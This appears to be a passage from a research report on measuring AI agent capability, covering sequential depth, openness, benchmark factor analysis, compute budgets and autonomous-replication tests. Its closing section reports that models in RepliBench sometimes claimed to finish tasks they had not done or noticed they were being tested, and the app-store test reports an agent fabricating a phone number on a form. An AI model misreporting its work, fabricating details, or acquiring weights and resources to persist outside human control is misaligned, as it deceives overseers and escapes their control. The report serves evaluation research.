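$$W^* = \min_{a \in \mathcal{A}} |a|, \qquad D^* = \min_{\pi} \max_{e \in \mathcal{E}} n_\pi(e)$$

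In the formula for work, 𝒜 is the set of all command sequences that complete the task in its actual environment, and |a| is the number of lines in the sequence a. In the formula for sequential depth, ℰ is the set of environments that the agent cannot tell apart before it starts, such as computers with different software versions or default settings. A strategy π chooses each batch of commands based on what the agent has seen so far, and n is the number of turns π takes in environment e. Sequential depth is the number of turns the best strategy takes in its worst environment in ℰ.

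A step can depend on an earlier step's answer without requiring another turn. Huang and colleagues showed this with ten-step tasks in which each step needed the answer to the one before. Because a plain file listed all ten steps from the start, the two models they later used for their measurements could write a script that passed each answer along, and they finished within three turns. In a control task, each answer was the key for decrypting the next step, so the agent had to read each result before it knew what to do next. No model finished six of those steps in three turns.

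In realistic tasks, the extra turns come from surprises. In one task that Huang and colleagues built, the agent has to make a networking plug-in work with a newer version of the program that uses it. Copying the plug-in into the new version's folder produces no error, but the program looks for plug-ins somewhere else, so the agent has to try loading the plug-in to find out whether it works.

### The turn-capped test

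To estimate sequential depth, Huang and colleagues tell an agent that it has a limited number of turns and stop it when it reaches the limit. They try limits of 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80 turns, with up to two runs at each, and record the smallest limit at which the agent passes. They do this with two inexpensive models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash, and use the lower result. They estimate work by the number of lines in the task's reference solution.

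The audit covered 734 tasks from six existing datasets. Software generated the tasks in four of them, and people wrote or reviewed the tasks in the other two, Terminal-Bench 2.0 and TerminalWorld-Verified. The figures below cover only the tasks that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash could solve without a limit.

| Dataset | Solved tasks | Share passed within three turns | Median turns without a limit | Median lines of work |
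|---|---|---|---|---|
| TMax (generated) | 94 | 100% | 5 | 58 |
| FACET (generated) | 53 | 92% | 7 | 204 |
| SETA (generated) | 91 | 98% | 5 | 25 |
| RST (generated) | 58 | 79% | 7 | 119 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 37 | 89% | 8 | 44 |
| TerminalWorld-Verified | 68 | 90% | 9 | 11 |

Of the 296 tasks the model solved in the generated datasets, it solved 278 (94%) within three turns. In TMax and SETA, it solved nearly nine in ten of these in a single turn, sending every command without reading any output. The generated tasks required more work than those made by people, with a median of 68 lines against 17, but they were no deeper. Counting turns without limiting them would have hidden this, because models often take more turns than they need.

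### Whether sequential depth makes tasks harder

Huang and colleagues compared the sequential depth of tasks with how often other models passed them, using published results for the 105 solved tasks in the two human-made datasets. Deeper tasks tended to be harder. With work held fixed, the partial rank correlation between sequential depth and pass rate was −0.31, and on Terminal-Bench 2.0 alone it was −0.49. Once sequential depth was held fixed, the number of turns a model took when its turns weren't limited had almost no relationship with the pass rate (+0.06).

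A correlation of −0.31 is modest. Its square is about 0.10, so sequential depth accounts for roughly a tenth of the variation in rank that work leaves unexplained. When Huang and colleagues split the tasks into four groups, only the group with both high work and high sequential depth was unusually hard. On a scale from 0 for the hardest task in a dataset to 1 for the easiest, that group averaged 0.29, while the other three averaged between 0.53 and 0.59. Long scripts that needed no feedback were not unusually hard, and neither were short tasks with several rounds of feedback. An evaluator who records only one of the two quantities would therefore miss the combination that causes the difficulty.

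The estimate of sequential depth depends on which models are tested. GLM-5.3-Flash lowered it for 40 of the 160 existing tasks it ran on. A model that knows more about old software versions can prepare for more surprises in advance, so the same task may need fewer turns next year. When models passed a task in one turn, they wrote about twice as much text as they did without a turn limit, which suggests that they reasoned instead of looking. The estimate also depends on the harness, which shows only part of a long output and makes the agent spend extra turns waiting for slow commands.

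The test gives no estimate for a task that no model can pass. The depth figures omit 333 of the 734 tasks because DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash did not solve them, and some of the deepest tasks may be among those 333. The authors also mostly chose tasks that some model had already passed, and left out any that needed special hardware or large downloads.

Chance failures could also make a task look deeper than it is. If a model fails both runs at a limit that was sufficient, the depth estimate rises, and this will happen most often on tasks that are hard for other reasons. To check, Huang and colleagues looked only at tasks that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash passed both times without a limit. The correlation became stronger, at −0.43, so chance failures are unlikely to explain it.

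### How errors compound

Huang and colleagues also built 105 tasks with much more sequential depth. Most have six segments, which the agent receives one at a time, and later segments usually build on what earlier ones left behind. A run ends at the first segment the agent fails. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 54 of the tasks, and 44 of those needed a limit of at least 40 turns.

Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed an average of 88% of the segments it reached, and GLM-5.3-Flash passed 74%. Over six segments, these rates give

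$$0.88^6 \approx 0.46, \qquad 0.74^6 \approx 0.16$$

The actual shares of runs that passed all six segments were 47% and 16%. This close match doesn't show that failures in different segments are independent, because the averages are geometric means of the pass rates at each segment, and multiplying those pass rates gives the share of runs that finish. A difference of 14 percentage points per segment becomes a nearly threefold difference over the whole task. If the same rates held for twelve segments, 22% of Claude Sonnet 5.5's runs would finish and only 3% of GLM-5.3-Flash's, an eightfold difference.

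The same arithmetic helps explain why time horizons can grow so quickly. If an agent passes each segment with probability q, the number of segments it can complete half the time is

$$n_{50} = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln q}$$

If segments are independent, an agent that succeeds at 88% of them has a 50% chance of completing a task 5.4 segments long. At 94%, that length is 11.2 segments. Halving the failure rate from 12% to 6% therefore roughly doubles the length of task the agent can complete with the same reliability, although the success rate per segment rises by only six percentage points.

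An agent that notices its mistakes can do much better than this formula predicts. Suppose GLM-5.3-Flash could detect every failed segment and try it once more, with the same chance of success. Its success rate per segment would rise from 74% to 93%, and its chance of finishing all six from 16% to 66%, which is higher than Claude Sonnet 5.5's chance without retries. In practice, 20% of GLM-5.3-Flash's runs ended because it submitted its work within three turns without checking it. Whether errors compound therefore depends on both how often an agent makes mistakes and how often it checks its work.

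### Openness: tasks that leave decisions to the agent

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel treat openness as part of goal complexity, which they rate from GC.0 to GC.5. They contrast turning off a light with choosing the right interest rate for a national economy. A system at GC.0 has no goal. At GC.1 it pursues a single goal fairly directly, and at GC.2 its single goal requires a more complex sequence of actions. At GC.3 it can break a complex goal into subgoals, and at GC.4 it can balance and sequence many subgoals that may be hard in themselves. At GC.5 it can also set its own goals without limit and interpret vague instructions.

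This scale combines length, dependence and openness in one ranking, and openness appears only at the top. But even a short task can be vague. An assistant can correctly interpret an underspecified goal, such as "make this email friendlier", without being able to coordinate a dozen subgoals, and the scale has no level for such a system. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also suggest using the length of a plan, compared with what people need, as a stand-in for goal complexity. That measure would be nearly the same as a time horizon and would leave out openness.

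METR's tasks are self-contained and well specified, and a program can score them. Most jobs involve dealing with other people, meeting standards that no program can check, and using context that an outsider doesn't have, such as earlier conversations or familiarity with a company's code. METR calls many of these features "messy", and it found that agents did worse on its messier tasks. In later work, it found that agents' performance dropped substantially when it judged the results as a whole instead of scoring them automatically. This suggests that part of the measured depth on checkable tasks comes from work that passes the check but isn't fully usable.

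Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's November 2026 update includes more open-ended tasks. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Scoring an argument is presumably quick, so the length of the task is unlikely to explain that result. The result suggests that leading models can handle a week of checkable work and still have trouble with a short task that calls for judgement.

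*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a similar result from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Epoch gave six models tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee, not even the two that lead its general index of AI capabilities. However, when every model fails, the result doesn't show how close any of them came.

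### Why openness is the hardest to score

Measuring a time horizon requires tasks with a clear finishing point. METR can say that a task takes people two hours because a program determines when they have completed it. If the task were to choose a promising research direction, one person might stop after an hour and another after a month, both satisfied. Their times would partly reflect how each person interpreted the task, so the average would no longer measure its difficulty.

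An evaluator can score an open task by writing down exactly what counts as success, but this makes the task less open and easier to train for. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* that any task specified precisely enough for a benchmark is also specified precisely enough to optimise for. The alternative is to have experts judge the results, which is slow and expensive and makes scores from different groups hard to compare.

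Kapoor and colleagues recommend a small number of long, realistic tasks that researchers study in detail. They call these open-world evaluations and describe them along five dimensions:

- whether the agent works in a live setting with real users or services
- whether the task would take a person days or weeks, with many interdependent steps
- whether there are few enough tasks to examine each closely
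- whether people may help when the agent meets an obstacle unrelated to the ability under test
- whether researchers judge the result mainly by reading the agent's logs

They call the first of these "openness", but a live setting is different from a vague goal. An agent could have precise instructions for a task on a real website, or vague ones in a closed simulation. The first two dimensions describe the task and its setting. The other three describe how researchers run the evaluation, so calling an evaluation "open-world" doesn't establish how open its task is.

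### The app-publishing test

For their first test, Kapoor and colleagues asked an agent to develop a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. Besides writing the code, the agent had to sign the app, publish a privacy policy, complete Apple's forms and get the app through review. It succeeded, with one avoidable intervention by a person after it forgot where it had stored some credentials. The test cost about $1,000, of which $25 went on developing the app and nearly all the rest on repeatedly checking whether Apple had finished its review.

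The result shows that an agent could handle a chain of different steps on a live platform. It is weaker evidence about how agents handle open tasks, because this agent had a clear goal and Apple's review provided an outside check on its work. According to the logs, the agent also made up a phone number for the review form. A benchmark that checked only whether the app appeared in the store would have recorded a success and missed the fabrication.

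A single success shows that an agent can do a task, but not that it can do it reliably. Published results are more misleading if failures go unreported. If twenty groups each make one attempt at a task with a 5% success rate, there is a 64% chance that at least one will have a success to publish. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that a one-off success is weak evidence of how a typical attempt would go, and they recommend reporting success rates over many attempts or per dollar where that is affordable.

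One success in testing may be enough to justify concern if a harmful task can be retried without detection, but it is much less informative if the first failure would alert a defender. Human help during a test also makes the result harder to interpret. It can get an agent past an irrelevant obstacle such as a CAPTCHA, and a malicious user could give the same help, but a system acting alone would not have it.

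### How the computing budget changes measured depth

Most evaluations stop agents at a fixed computing budget, usually measured in tokens, which are pieces of text about the length of a short word. *More compute, more capability*, a study by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task increased the leading models' 80% time horizon on short, self-contained cybersecurity tasks from about 2 hours to about 14. AISI had previously found that horizons at the smaller budget doubled every 4.7 months. At that rate, the same sevenfold increase would take about 13 months of progress.

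A small token budget lowers measured depth in particular, because agents run out of tokens on long tasks first. AISI found that the fewest tokens any agent needed for a task rose with the time a skilled person would take, roughly as a power law with an exponent between 0.7 and 1. A task ten times as long therefore needed about five to ten times as many tokens. One simulated network attack would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget of less than 30 million tokens. An evaluator using a smaller budget would have recorded running out of tokens as a lack of ability.

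The budget also affects the apparent rate of progress, because newer models gain more from extra computing. For models from the past year, AISI's trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. Two evaluators using different budgets could therefore test the same models on the same tasks and disagree about both the models' depth and how fast it is growing.

An agent can use its budget for one long attempt or several shorter ones in parallel. Parallel attempts raise the chance that at least one succeeds, but adding more won't help if each is too short for a task with high sequential depth.

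Extra compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit. On HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, every model stopped improving within its usual compute budget. Open tasks often give an agent no such way to check its work, so a larger budget may reveal much more depth on long technical tasks than on tasks that call for judgement.

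## Whether breadth and depth come apart in the scores of real models

Breadth and depth have different definitions, but newer models usually have more of both. If the two always rise together, one score could stand in for both measures. The argument for a single score has three steps:

1. Across models, scores on different benchmarks rise and fall together.
2. One statistical factor accounts for most of the differences between models.
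3. One number per model is therefore enough.

The evidence for the first two steps is strong. The third doesn't follow from them, and most studies relevant to it compare benchmarks that mix breadth and depth.

### Scores on different benchmarks rise together

Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between the benchmarks it compares. A rank correlation measures how similarly two benchmarks rank models. The median is 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two maths tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories, such as a maths test and a coding test. A model's rank on one benchmark is therefore only a slightly better guide to its rank on another when both are in the same category.

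Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, found the same pattern on the public leaderboard of Artificial Analysis, an independent tester. The data cover twelve benchmarks and 421 configurations, each consisting of one model at one reasoning setting. Eight of the benchmarks test knowledge, science, coding, reading long documents and following instructions. The other four stand in for paid work, such as professional assignments, command-line jobs and banking procedures. Zhu's main results come from the 96 configurations that have scores on all twelve benchmarks. All 66 pairs of benchmarks correlate positively, with an average rank correlation of 0.79.

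### How factor analysis works

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others. He proposed that a single hidden quantity, general intelligence or g, explained the pattern. Factor analysis looks for hidden quantities of this kind. With one factor, it assumes that

$$z_j = \lambda_j f + \varepsilon_j$$

Here z is a model's score on benchmark j, rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 across models. The factor f is the hidden quantity, with one value per model. The loading λ is how strongly the benchmark depends on the factor, and ε is the part of the score specific to that benchmark, including noise.

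If this equation is right, the correlation between two benchmarks is the product of their loadings. Benchmarks with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 would correlate at 0.72. Factor analysis starts with the correlations and finds the loadings that fit them best. The square of a loading is the share of a benchmark's variance that the factor explains, so a loading of 0.9 leaves 19% unexplained.

An analyst can add more factors and compare their sizes by summing the squared loadings of each. In Zhu's three-factor version the sums are 7.79, 2.34 and 0.32, so the first factor accounts for 74.5% of the common variance, the part that the three factors explain between them. It accounts for about 65% of the twelve benchmarks' total variance of 12. In principal component analysis, a related method that doesn't separate shared variance from variance specific to each benchmark, the first component accounts for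 79.4% of the total.

Zhu used parallel analysis to decide how many factors to keep. This method compares the real data with random numbers in a table of the same size, and keeps a dimension only if it accounts for more variance than 95% of its random counterparts. The first dimension accounts for as much variance as 9.53 benchmarks, above the random threshold of 1.79. The second accounts for as much as 0.91 benchmarks, below its threshold of 1.57, so the method keeps one factor. Zhu reported the 74.5% from a three-factor version because a single factor accounts for 100% of the common variance by definition.

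### How dominant the general factor is

A general factor is a single dimension that accounts for most of the shared variation in a set of scores. Several other studies have found one in AI models. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed 156 models, and all ten of their benchmarks had loadings above 0.76 on the general factor. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, used multiple-choice puzzles from the BIG-Bench Hard collection. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, analysed major models released between 2019 and 2025. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* covers benchmarks created since 2023 and uses estimates for missing scores.

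| Study | Data behind the figure | Share of the first dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu | 96 configurations, 12 benchmarks | 74.5% of common variance |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 models, 10 benchmarks | 75% of total variance |
| Kearns | 4,395 models, 19 sets of puzzles | 72% of common variance |
| Krakauer | 19 models, 5 benchmarks | 90% of total variance |
| Epoch AI | Models with at least 8 scores | About half of total variance |

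The shares of common and total variance aren't directly comparable. The close agreement between the first two rows is also weaker evidence than it looks, because both studies took their scores from the Artificial Analysis leaderboard. The number of factors depends on the choice of tests and models too. The *ADELE technical blog* notes that one earlier study of language models found three factors and another found one. It attributes such conflicts to studies that don't meet the method's preconditions, including a set of tests that covers most of the relevant abilities. Still, every study in the table found a large first dimension, so the second step of the argument holds for ordinary benchmarks.

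### How well one number works

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) builds a single capability scale from 179 models and 38 benchmarks. It applies the item response formula for capability to whole benchmarks instead of single questions, so a model whose capability C equals a benchmark's difficulty is expected to score 50%. Epoch AI now publishes a regularly updated version of the scale as the Epoch Capabilities Index.

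The scale also predicts METR's time horizons. Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line from capability to the logarithm of the horizon on about 60% of the models with both measures, then tested it on the rest. The line accounted for 85% of the variance (R² = 0.85), and the resulting formula, in minutes, is

$$\text{time horizon} = e^{\,3.69\,C - 4.58}$$

GPT-5's capability score of 2.65 gives a predicted time horizon of 181 minutes, which is between METR's own two estimates of 138 and 214 minutes. For this model at least, a general score therefore predicts this measure of depth about as closely as METR's two estimates agree.

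Some analysts already use a general index where they can't measure depth. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* estimates a 50% horizon of 40.3 hours for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. The longest task in METR's collection at the time took 30 hours, so METR could not have checked the figure. *PACE* (2026) makes a related case for replacing expensive agent tests with cheaper ones. It argues that SWE-bench, a test of repairing software, requires planning, writing code and checking it, all of which cheaper benchmarks also measure.

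Ho and colleagues are more cautious about what their scale means. They assumed for simplicity that one number cleanly captures a model's capabilities, but they say this "is of course not the case". An R² of 0.85 also leaves room for large errors. If one standard deviation in the sample's horizons is a factor of ten, a typical prediction would be wrong by a factor of about 2.4, which is the difference between a ten-hour task and a 24-hour one.

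### What a dominant factor can hide

Breadth and depth can be distinct abilities even when the first component explains most of the variance. If they are the only two measures and they correlate at r, the first component's share of the total variance is (1 + r)/2. A correlation of 0.8 gives 90%, the highest figure in the table. The other 10% consists entirely of differences between a model's breadth and its depth, which may matter a great deal for a danger that depends on only one of them.

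The share of variance due to general capability also depends on how much the models differ in it. Suppose a model's score on long tasks is the sum of its general capability and a separate deviation in depth, which has a standard deviation of 3 points. Across many years of models, general capability might have a standard deviation of 10 points, and it would account for 100/109, or 92%, of the variance in scores on long tasks. Among the leading models of a single year, its standard deviation might be only 2 points, and it would account for 4/13, or 31%, even though the tasks and the underlying abilities were the same. Evaluators usually have to judge the newest models, so their situation is closer to the second case.

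A general factor can appear even when there is no general ability. As Krakauer notes, Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that scores on mental tests can correlate because the tests draw on some of the same abilities. If twelve benchmarks each drew on a random 80 of 100 unrelated skills, any two would share about 64 skills, so their scores would correlate at about 64/80, or 0.8. The first component would then account for about 82% of the total variance, slightly more than in Zhu's data.

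Epoch AI describes two explanations for the general factor in AI models. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated. In a "contingent" world, abilities are separate, but customers want all of them and developers have the money to improve them at the same time. Benchmark scores look much the same in both worlds. But in a deep world, a higher general score would be a sign of progress on a harmful task that nobody had tested. In a contingent world, performance on that task might lag far behind until a developer trained for it or for something close to it, and then catch up with little change in the general score.

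### Several factors against one average

A more direct test of the third step is whether a richer description of a model gives better forecasts than a single number. The improvement from adding a second measure to a first is called incremental prediction. Zhu hid one benchmark at a time, described each configuration using its scores on the other eleven, and predicted the hidden scores of configurations that weren't used to fit the statistical model. One description was the plain average of the eleven scores, and another was a set of three factor scores.

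On the four benchmarks of paid work, the average accounted for 77% of the variance and the three factors for 81%. The factors reduced the mean squared error by 0.037 (95% confidence interval 0.019 to 0.055), about a sixth of the error left by the average. The result was nearly the same with one configuration per model, and two, four or five factors also beat the average. The average is therefore a very good summary, but it leaves out some useful information.

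The advantage of three factors over the average depends on the prediction method. It appeared with ridge regression and elastic net, which add up the inputs with fixed weights. With random forests and gradient boosting, which repeatedly split the data at thresholds, using three factors instead of the average increased the error by 0.23 and 0.18, respectively. The linear methods deserve more weight here because they made smaller errors with either set of inputs, and 96 configurations are few for learning thresholds. But Zhu's plan didn't specify a method in advance, and a result that reverses when the method changes needs confirmation on new data.

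The gain is also not specific to long or practical tasks. With ridge regression, the three factors improved predictions of the eight other benchmarks by an average of 0.048. When Zhu hid one of the four benchmarks of paid work, the other three stayed among the predictors. For Terminal-Bench 2.1, the predictors even included Terminal-Bench Hard, another set of command-line tasks, so some of the gain may come from having a very similar test available. Zhu did not run the stricter test of hiding all four at once.

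### Release date and model size

Newer models tend to be better at nearly everything, so release date is a confounder that can make two abilities correlate even if progress on one never helps the other. In Zhu's data, release date alone accounts for about half the variance in the first factor (R² = 0.505).

Zhu removed the trend by fitting a straight line to each benchmark's scores against release date and analysing the residuals. The first factor's share of common variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The 95% interval for this 14.9-point drop runs from −5.3 to 32.7, so the data are compatible with no drop. When Zhu kept only one configuration per model, the drop was 24.1 points. Krakauer made the same kind of adjustment, and the first component's share of total variance fell from 90% to 77%. The general factor weakened in both studies but didn't disappear.

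Kearns looked instead at model size, measured by the number of adjustable values in a model. Removing the effect of size lowered the average rank correlation between the 19 sets of puzzles from 0.64 to 0.48. When the analysis included size, two factors accounting for 41% and 36% of the common variance replaced the one dominant factor. Kearns concludes from this that the general factor is mostly a stand-in for size.

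That conclusion goes too far. The version with 41% and 36% includes model size, but it also puts the scores on a different mathematical scale from the original. Kearns reports that a version with the new scale but without model size has almost the same factors, at 41% and 37%, so the change of scale, not the inclusion of size, seems to have split the dominant factor. The fall in the average correlation is better evidence that size matters, but 0.48 is still substantial.

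Wide date ranges also affect the link between general capability and time horizon. Epoch AI warns that METR's estimates extend from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and that almost any benchmark would rank models released so far apart in the same order. This probably explains much of the R² of 0.85 in Ho and colleagues. Comparing models released within a few months of one another would better test whether general capability and depth diverge.

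Newer models really are more capable, and Zhu points out that adjusting for date removes this progress along with any coincidence of timing. If depth has grown steadily and made models more dangerous, the adjusted analysis will understate how well depth predicts danger.

### Signs of a second dimension

In Epoch AI's analysis, the second component separates tasks for agents from vision and maths. Its largest positive weights are on simulated office work, operating a computer and building factories in the video game Factorio. Its largest negative weights are on understanding video, predicting physical events from pictures and very hard maths problems. The five models that score highest on it are all Claude models, so Epoch AI calls it "Claudiness". The component was only borderline significant in the parallel analysis.

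Later data from Epoch AI support the idea that developers specialise. *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that across most generations, Claude models have been better at software and worse at maths than their general index implies, although the gap in maths may be narrowing. These figures come from separate indices for each subject. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that a model with a general index of 155 and a maths index of 160 does as well on maths tests as would be expected of a model with a general index of 160. Because all the indices are put on the same scale, they can show that a model is unusually good at maths, but not whether maths is improving faster than other subjects.

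The agent component may not measure depth, even though tasks for agents usually take many steps. These tasks also require different skills, such as using a mouse or editing files, and a lab that trains its models on those skills could produce the same component without increasing the length of task the models can manage. The very hard maths problems at the other end of the component may also take a specialist a long time.

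Zhu's three-factor version has the same ambiguity. After the adjustment for date, Terminal-Bench 2.1 (1.01), GDPval (0.84) and Terminal-Bench Hard (0.82) load heavily on one factor. Loadings can exceed 1 because the factors are correlated. This factor seems to reflect the ability to complete practical tasks, but a test of broad factual knowledge that penalises made-up answers also loads on it at 0.69, higher than two of the four benchmarks of paid work. Parallel analysis doesn't support a second or third factor here, so Zhu treats the pattern as exploratory.

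Kearns found a smaller factor that is closer to sequential dependence. It accounts for 14% of the common variance, appears mostly in the largest models, and has its highest loadings on puzzles that require several steps of reasoning or tracking objects as they change places. But these puzzles are short multiple-choice questions, so scores on them give little evidence about performance on work that takes hours.

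Krakauer tracked the general factor over time using four benchmarks. The first component explained 92% of the variance among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 80% among seven models from the following six months, and 64% among four later models. Krakauer suggests that a second factor emerged with models trained to reason at length, and that it separates "depth of search" from "breadth of recall". This factor separates hard maths and science questions from general knowledge, simpler arithmetic and short programs, which is different from the distinction between breadth and depth as defined here.

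The decline is also uncertain. With four models and four benchmarks, random scores would give a first component that explains about 60% of the variance, so 64% is weak evidence of any structure. Models released close together also differ less in general capability, which lowers the share, as explained earlier. When Krakauer added models one at a time and kept the older ones, the first component stayed above 90%.

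The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) replaces the single scale with four: abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, agent tasks and older question-answering tests. The agent scale depends mainly on long tasks such as repairing software and completing freelance jobs. The four scales predicted omitted scores much better than one scale did. However, the data include human test-takers, who find some puzzles easy that models find hard. A single scale can't represent both orders of difficulty, so part of the improvement may come from differences between people and models. Only 6% of the possible scores were available, and the analysis settled on these four scales only after the lab added assumptions about which people and models should be better than others.

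The four-scale model also lets a strong skill make up for a weak one. The calculation did not converge for an alternative version in which a benchmark requires all its skills at once. That version would suit a harmful project that fails if any one skill is missing. Even a model with several scales can therefore give a wrong estimate of the danger if it combines them in the wrong way.

### Why ordinary benchmarks cannot separate breadth from depth

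All of these studies compare benchmarks, and benchmarks differ in subject, format, length and openness at the same time. If the long tasks all involve software and the short ones are all science questions, a model that does unusually well on the long tasks may have more depth or may be better at software. Analysts can't determine which from those scores, whatever statistical method they use and however many models they include.

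METR's time horizon measures task length directly, but mostly on technical tasks, so comparing it with a general index contrasts long technical work with a mixture of many kinds of work. According to a comment on *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index*, a higher index requires progress on several benchmarks that are difficult for other models, while a higher time horizon requires more consistent success at longer coding tasks. A model can also raise its general index without gaining breadth, because the index does not count task types. For example, it could get much better at a few hard benchmarks for task types on which it already met the standard.

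A test could separate breadth from depth by using a grid of task types and task lengths. For example, an evaluator could choose twenty task types and write tasks of each type that take a skilled person five minutes, an hour, a day and a week. Breadth could be the number of types on which a model completes five-minute tasks at least half the time. To measure depth, the evaluator could find the longest task length at which the model succeeds half the time for each type it can do at all, then take the median. The two measures should use different tasks, because a lucky or unlucky result on a shared task would affect both.

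Such a grid is expensive, and some cells may be impossible to fill. A week-long task of recalling facts, for example, would just be hundreds of short tasks. Huang and colleagues separated the amount of work from sequential depth, but only in terminal tasks, so their results don't cover breadth.

### What a fair test would need

Evaluators want to know whether breadth, depth or both predict a danger such as autonomous replication. To find out, they need to score that danger on tasks they don't use to measure breadth or depth. Otherwise, the result would be close to a tautology. Zhu's study can't settle the question because it only tests whether some benchmarks on a leaderboard predict others.

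They also need models with similar breadth but different depth, and vice versa. Models from different labs may provide a few such comparisons. In Ho and colleagues' data, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was better at repairing software than expected from its general score, and some Gemini models were better than expected at identifying where a photograph was taken. A developer could create cleaner comparisons by training two copies of one model, one on long tasks of a few types and the other on short tasks of many types. Any difference between their danger scores would be much easier to attribute to the training.

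Another option, which takes fewer resources, is to run the same model with different computing budgets. AISI's results suggest that this would change measured depth but leave breadth on short tasks about the same. However, it tests only one source of depth. A model that runs out of tokens and one that loses track of its plan may fail at the same length of task but behave differently on a dangerous task.

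An evaluator should fit three formulas, one with breadth alone, one with depth alone and one with both, then compare their prediction errors on models held out from the fitting. All versions of a model should be on the same side of the split, because otherwise a formula could be fitted to near-copies of the models it is tested on. The most realistic test would use older models to predict newer ones, since that is the forecast safety teams have to make.

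Finally, the test has to account for release date. Evaluators can compare models released within the same few months, or include release date in every formula and check whether breadth and depth still improve the forecast. Removing the trend over time also removes real progress, so they should report the results with and without the adjustment.

### How many models it would take

Suppose breadth and depth correlate with each other at 0.8. Breadth correlates with a danger score at 0.6, and depth correlates with it at 0.7. The formula for partial correlation from the start of the report gives

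$$r_{BR\cdot D} = \frac{0.6 - 0.8 \times 0.7}{\sqrt{(1-0.64)(1-0.49)}} \approx 0.09$$

$$r_{DR\cdot B} = \frac{0.7 - 0.8 \times 0.6}{\sqrt{(1-0.64)(1-0.36)}} \approx 0.46$$

Depth alone accounts for 49% of the variance in the danger score, breadth alone for 36%, and the two together for 49.4%. In this example, an evaluator who already knows a model's depth learns almost nothing more about its danger score from its breadth, but one who knows only its breadth would learn much more by measuring depth. A single average of the two would have looked like a good predictor and hidden this difference.

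These figures would be convincing only with enough models. The usual 95% interval for a partial correlation r, with one quantity held fixed and n models, is

$$\tanh\left(\operatorname{artanh}(r) \pm \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{n-4}}\right)$$

| Models | Interval for depth (0.46) | Interval for breadth (0.09) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.30 to 0.86 | −0.61 to 0.71 |
| 100 | 0.29 to 0.60 | −0.11 to 0.29 |

Ten models are too few to show whether depth has a strong relationship with the danger, none or a negative one. A hundred are enough to show that depth adds something, but not whether breadth adds a modest amount or nothing. The intervals also assume that the models are independent, and ten versions of one model provide much less information than ten unrelated models.

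Holding release date fixed as well could lower both partial correlations. If date correlates at 0.7 with each of breadth, depth and the danger score, which is close to its correlation with Zhu's first factor, the partial correlation falls from 0.46 to 0.36 for depth and from 0.09 to −0.05 for breadth.

Without the adjustment for date, an evaluator would need about 20 models before the interval for a partial correlation of 0.46 excluded zero, and about 440 for a partial correlation of 0.09. Zhu's leaderboard had only 89 distinct models with scores on all twelve benchmarks, and far fewer models have been tested for dangerous capabilities. If evaluators chose or trained models so that breadth and depth no longer correlated, and each still had the same effect on the danger score, about 160 models would be enough to detect the effect of breadth.

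## Autonomous replication: a chain of different skills

An AI system that replicates without help has to do several different things, which the UK's AISI groups into four: obtaining the model's weights, obtaining money or computing power, setting up a working copy on new machines, and persisting, which means keeping access to those machines and staying out of human control. Getting past a company's security takes different skills from persuading someone to hand over money, and neither is much like keeping a network of machines running for months. Because a system that lacks one of the four abilities can't make up for it by being excellent at the other three, its weakest required ability can matter more than its average.

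Being able to replicate also isn't enough to make a system dangerous. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, points out that some systems might spread widely even though they are far from capable of large-scale harm.

### How RepliBench tests the parts

In 2025 AISI's *RepliBench* turned these four requirements into tests. AISI used a version of fault tree analysis, in which engineers start from the failure of a whole system and work backwards to the parts that could cause it. AISI started instead from a successful replication and divided each requirement into smaller ones until it could test them, which gave 20 task families. AISI reports 65 individual tasks in one place and 86 in another. TakeoverBench, a site that tracks such evaluations, also lists 86.

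AISI tested seven models in a sealed environment, with simulated versions of outside services where possible. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a pass@10 above 50% in 15 of the 20 families, but on the hardest variants in only nine. Models were good at tasks with well-defined interfaces, such as renting a suitable machine from a cloud provider. They sometimes persuaded simulated people to give them money. They failed completely at a bank-style identity check, and they struggled to set up lasting copies from scratch or to get past more realistic protections on the weights.

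Some of the failures had little to do with skill. Models sometimes reported finishing a task without having done anything, stopped early despite instructions, or skipped steps that seemed ethically dubious. Some noticed that they were in a simulation and refused to continue. RepliBench scores therefore reflect willingness as well as ability, and may understate what a model could do if it tried.

### Breadth at two levels of difficulty

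The counts of fifteen and nine families both measure breadth, at two levels of difficulty. The drop shows that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could do easy versions of many required tasks but hard versions of fewer. It doesn't show that the model lacked depth, because a task can become harder without getting longer, being more open-ended or having steps that depend more on one another. For example, stronger encryption on a set of weights may make the same step too hard for a model.

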